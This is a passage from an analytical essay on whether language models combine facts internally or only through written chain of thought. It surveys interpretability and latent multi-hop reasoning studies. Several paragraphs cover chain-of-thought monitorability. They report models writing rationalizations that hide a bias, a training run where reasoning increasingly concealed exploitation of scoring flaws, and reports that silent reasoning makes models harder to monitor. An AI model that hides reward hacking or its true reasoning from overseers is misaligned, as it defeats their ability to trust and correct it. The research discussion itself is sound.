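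Beckmann and Queloz deny that this disqualifies models from understanding. They argue that people look for a few simple principles partly because they can't keep many rules in mind, and a language model has no such limit. They may be right about understanding, but recombination depends on how general the routes are. Two parallel routes that both work for any name would satisfy the common-cause criterion well enough, while two hundred routes that each work for a few names would be closer to a list, even if the model's answers were good.

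### Parts that a network has but doesn't use

Most of the evidence against recombination comes from small networks trained for a single purpose. The clearest case is a transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained in 2024. It failed at new combinations of hidden variables, though the researchers could read those variables from its activations.

The failure therefore came after the parts were available. Vegner and colleagues point out that a single unsystematic stage between a system's representations and its output is enough to hide those representations. Similarly, Llama sometimes had the right concept vector but gave the wrong answer, though in those cases it may simply not have learned the right word. Kobayashi's result shows that a probe can find every part a task requires in a network that can't recombine them, but it doesn't show that large models have the same fault.

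*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) trained other small transformers on between 30 and 100 sequences of simple functions, and they then handled 3,125 new sequences almost perfectly. But these networks wrote out the result of each step, so every function received its input as text, in the same form as in training. No later stage had to use an internal state from a combination that was absent from training.

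### Phrases without a single location

Aljaafari and colleagues (2025) looked for a layer where larger language models put together the meaning of a phrase. They averaged the activations of the tokens in a word or phrase into a single vector, then tested whether the models could still do tasks such as finding the word that fits a definition. If a layer had already merged the tokens into one meaning, averaging there should have done little harm. They found no such layer, and averaging hurt performance more in larger models.

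*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how Llama 2 7B joins the two tokens of a split word. Replacing the attention output in one early layer closed 53 percent of the gap between the wrong word and the right one, by far the largest effect of any component. The same replacement had about an eighth of that effect on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat".

These findings are compatible, since a split word is a fixed unit that the model has processed many times, while a phrase can combine almost any words. A phrase whose representation is spread across its words isn't evidence against recombination either. In the binding experiments, the states for Alice and France stayed at their own words, and the model connected them when the task required it. Averaging those states would have destroyed the separation that binding depended on. Aljaafari and colleagues found evidence against a single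 finished state for each phrase, but the generality constraint doesn't require such a state.

### The same picture from different parts

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from an open-ended process in which people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program bred new networks from the networks that drew them. The researchers trained others to reproduce the same pictures by the usual method of reducing errors. They could see how each network built its picture by displaying each unit's contribution as an image.

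The bred networks tended to have orderly parts. The trained networks split information that belonged together into separate pieces, which interfered with functions that should have been independent. For instance, a network could draw a symmetrical face with one mechanism for both halves or with an unrelated mechanism for each. The researchers call the disorderly organization "fractured and entangled" and suspect that large models have it too.

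The comparison shows that a network can produce correct output everywhere without having orderly parts. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a network that draws only one picture gains nothing by sharing parts between pictures. Training can also produce sharing. Beckmann and Queloz describe a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers on a circle of 113, as we add hours on a clock. At first it memorized the sums in its training data and failed at others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the others right, because it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add the angles. This happened only when training also penalized large weights. For a while the network contained both methods, and the researchers could disable either one to see how well the other worked.

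A large model can apparently have a shared representation for one concept and separate representations for different uses of another. Haiku used many of the same features for *opposite* in three languages, which is evidence against the idea that ordinary training always breaks concepts into unrelated pieces. But Llama 3.1 70B seems to have had no common state for *next*. Its activations fell into separate groups for known lists, puzzles about position, and rearranged alphabets.

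## Combining facts with and without writing the steps down

A language model's internal computation produces its text, but that text also affects later computation, because each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. A model that can't connect two concepts internally might be able to connect them after writing both down. Recombining words would then be part of how the model thinks, which would make it harder to separate from recombining representations.

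### Thinking on paper

Most leading chatbots can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of asking a model for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model can first write that the performer is John Lennon. The name is then in its input, with the same embeddings it would have in any other text about Lennon. Later forward passes can use the name as they normally would, however the model arrived at it.

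Writing also lets a model take more steps in a row. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and never back down during a forward pass. A model with 80 layers therefore can't carry out a chain of internal steps longer than 80 layers before it produces a token. If it writes 500 tokens, each depending on the one before, the chain can run through as many as

$$500 \times 80 = 40{,}000$$

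layers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measures a model's opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the related point that long serial reasoning has to go through the written text.

This is a reason to count the model and its text together as the thinker. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the mind of a man with a failing memory, if he relies on it as other people rely on their memories. Similarly, a model might have no internal link between Sally's job and her home, but always connect the two by writing her name. The model and its text together would then use one part, the written name, for both.

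In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) argues more broadly for treating language as a medium of thought. Rothschild claims that only AI systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across many domains, and suggests this is because language compresses information. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A sentence leaves out most of a scene's detail and keeps the facts we care about, which makes inference manageable. In a May 2026 note, Rothschild adds that the arrival of models that reason in writing supports this view.

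If Rothschild is right, writing could help a model whose internal states are as separate as the two maps of Carruthers's bee, because a sentence can draw on more than one of them. But the argument doesn't show that models reason in the text. Training on compressed descriptions might give a model compressed internal states, and it could reason with those instead.

### What has to happen off the page

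A written word has no effect on the model's output until a forward pass processes it, much as Lormand's little people have to read what is on their blackboards. To continue "John Lennon's spouse is" with "Yoko Ono", the model has to combine what it knows about Lennon with the relation *spouse* in a single pass. Writing the steps down divides a long problem into short ones, but each short one still requires some combination inside the model. Reading back its own output would not bring the random sentence generator any closer to thinking that Sally is tall.

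The written steps may also have little to do with the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer required). An argument can be clear and complete and still be a rationalization. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely on others.

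Training can weaken the connection further. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run that put training pressure on the written reasoning. When the model exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly, its reasoning failed to mention this 11.2 percent of the time at the start of training and 36.4 percent by the end. Training can also strengthen the connection. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) found that rewarding models for reasoning that was informative about their own output made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

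The case for treating a model's written steps as part of its thinking is stronger for some tasks than for others. The steps probably were part of it if the problem is too long to solve in one forward pass, but probably weren't if we can corrupt them without changing the answer. To find out what a model can combine internally, researchers have to stop it from writing the steps down.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

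Two-step questions are the usual test of how models combine facts. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without writing "Texas" first. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then looked up the capital of Texas, or it might have associated "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin" without representing Texas.

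The researchers found features for Texas that were active between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". Some of the replacements that weren't US states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer.

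Haiku's procedure for naming a capital therefore worked on states from other prompts as it had on Texas. A rule for copying words can't explain this, because neither Texas nor California appeared in the prompt. The experiment also goes further than the swap of *hot* for *small*, because Haiku had to work out Texas as an intermediate step. But the experiment is limited because Haiku also had a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, and because all the combinations were familiar, as in the experiment with opposites.

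### When the second fact comes too late

Earlier studies had found that models were inconsistent at combining facts without writing the steps down. In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether recall of Stevie Wonder in the model's activations was stronger when the prompt described him than when it described someone else. They then checked whether strengthening that recall made the model rely more on its stored information about his mother. For some kinds of question, the model seemed to take both steps in more than 80 percent of prompts. On average, however, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, recalling the singer. Larger models were better at that step but not at using the recalled information.

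A model can also get such questions right by accident. If "Scarlett Johansson" often appeared near "United States" in its training data, it may correctly say which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born without ever recalling the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. When the best models knew both facts, they combined them without writing the steps down about 80 percent of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5 percent if it was a year.

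Biran and colleagues proposed a reason for many of the failures. They found that when a model is asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it identifies John Lennon in its early layers and looks for his spouse only in later layers. But the fact about his spouse may be stored in the early layers, and the forward pass can't return to them once the model has identified Lennon.

To test this, the researchers copied activations from later layers into earlier ones and let the model continue from there. For up to 66 percent of the questions a model had gotten wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Some of these successes may have been luck, since the researchers could try many pairs of layers for each question. Still, the result suggests that the model often had both a usable state for Lennon and the fact about his spouse, but the state arrived too late. That would be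 a problem with the order of operations rather than evidence against the state being reusable.

### Two facts learned apart

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Owain Evans (2024) invented the facts to rule out memory altogether. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 trios of names. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the trios, the models also practiced answering combined questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born, both with and without writing the steps down. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 trios, for which they had learned only the two separate facts.

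The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They usually gave the right city when they could first write down that Russ is married to Hay, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Without the written step, Llama and Qwen assigned the right city about the same low probability as a city taken from another question.

Storage in the wrong order can't be the whole explanation. If each fact were equally likely to end up in earlier or later layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have gotten about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training only the lower layers on the facts about marriages and only higher layers on the facts about birthplaces, but its answers without written steps stayed close to chance. Training the activation at the end of "Russ's spouse" to represent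 Hay didn't help either. The model learned to do this only for the trios it practiced on.

The models did better when they had met the two facts in other ways.

| Where the model met the two facts | Silent answers |
|---|---|
| In separate fine-tuning documents | At chance |
| In the same fine-tuning document | Above chance |
| Together in the prompt, among facts about ten other trios | Above chance |
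| One in fine-tuning, the other in its original training | About 20% correct |

If a model succeeds when both facts come from the same document, this is weak evidence that it combined them, because it may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing. Facts in the prompt are easier to combine because the model can attend to both without recalling either from its weights.

The last row is the most informative. Llama learned, for example, that a fictional woman's favorite programming language is Scala, and then had to say who created that language. No training document connected the woman with Scala's creator, so the model could only get from one to the other by combining facts. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it knew over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones. If it had combined everything it knew, it would have scored about

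$$0.99 \times 0.65 \approx 64\%$$

so it managed a little less than a third of what was possible.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model has to use the invented name in two ways. It learns to produce "Hay" when asked about Russ's spouse, and separately to start from "Hay" when asked about a birthplace. A state that is good for producing a name may be useless for looking up a fact about that person. Wang and Sun had a similar suspicion about the reversal curse. Writing the name down solves the problem because it turns the model's output into an input.

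This account doesn't explain why a model can combine two facts without writing the steps down when just one of them is familiar. A word like "Scala" appears in many different positions in the training text, so the model may have learned to connect its two roles. It has had little chance to learn such a connection for a name that appeared only during fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

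### Silent answers from newer models

Newer models can combine facts silently much more often, at least when they know the facts from their original training. One set of questions pairs facts that have almost nothing to do with each other. For example, it asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, but very little text is likely to connect the two. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, got 60 percent, along with 34 percent of the three-step questions. (Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the test counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong.)

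Gemini reached those scores with prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after each question. Without this list, the scores fell to 46 and 18 percent. The listed numbers contain no information about Tesla or radon, so they can't have served as notes. They probably helped by giving the model more word positions at which to compute. Extra text can therefore improve a model's reasoning even when the text contains none of that reasoning.

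OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage longer chains of facts. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Replacing "Belgrade" with a description of the city adds steps. The table shows how often Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were right when they had to answer immediately.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
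|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These are selected examples, with 20 or 50 tries at each question. Few surnames have more than ten letters, so a model could sometimes succeed by naming a light element at random, which makes the 20 and 30 percent scores hard to interpret. But Astra's higher scores are too high to come from guessing, and the drop as the question gets longer is what we would expect if the model works through the steps in order and sometimes gets one wrong.

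The improvement extends to mathematics. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before their release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any working. No model the institute had previously tested got past problems that would take about 6 minutes. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

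Much of this ability seems to come from ordinary training on text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when the base model, before any training as a chatbot, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})\right)$$

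A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Draganover's blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gives further evidence of a strong correlation. The correlation makes sense because a base model has to predict each word in a single forward pass. When a text says that someone drove from Dallas to the state capital and then names the city, a model will predict the name better if it can combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas without writing the steps down. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to know more, so we can't tell from the correlation how they combine what they know.

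OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve silent reasoning. News reports have described Astra as a looped transformer, which runs its activations through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. Sebastian Raschka points out that nobody has confirmed this, and that making an ordinary model larger would also let it do more computation before each token. If the reports are right, the loop could help with the problem Biran and colleagues described. A state for Lennon that formed too late could go back through the layers that store the fact about his spouse, much as it did when the researchers moved it back by hand.

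### If a model could combine facts only in writing

A model that could combine separately learned facts in writing but never silently wouldn't necessarily violate Evans's constraint, which isn't about inference. If the model can read that Russ's spouse was born in Showing and answer questions about it, it may well be able to represent what the sentence says. People also fail to put facts together. You might know that your neighbor teaches at the local school and that the school is closed on Friday, and still be surprised to see her at home that morning.

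The failure would count against the more specific claim that the model has a single state for Hay. The model would seem to have one state for Hay as the answer to a question and another for Hay as the subject of one, connected only by the written word. Someone who counts the text as part of the thinker could reply that the word is the common cause. But the word can be the common cause only because the model, whenever it reads "Hay", forms a state that works with whatever relation comes next. So even on this view, part of the recombination happens inside the model. The model lacks a way to reach that state from conclusions it hasn't written down.

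The newer results show that this lack isn't general. Current models can pass an internal result to another operation, sometimes several times in a row, in combinations that probably nobody has written down. This is good evidence against the view that language models can recombine facts only by writing the steps down. Balesni's negative result may still hold, because the newer tests used facts that the models had learned in their original training. A correct answer without written steps also doesn't show which internal states produced it. To find out, we would need a swap like the one for Texas. For example, we could replace a model's state for 86 in the question about Tesla with its state for 66 from a question about Marie Curie's age at death. If the model uses the same kind of state in both questions, its answer should change from radon to dysprosium.
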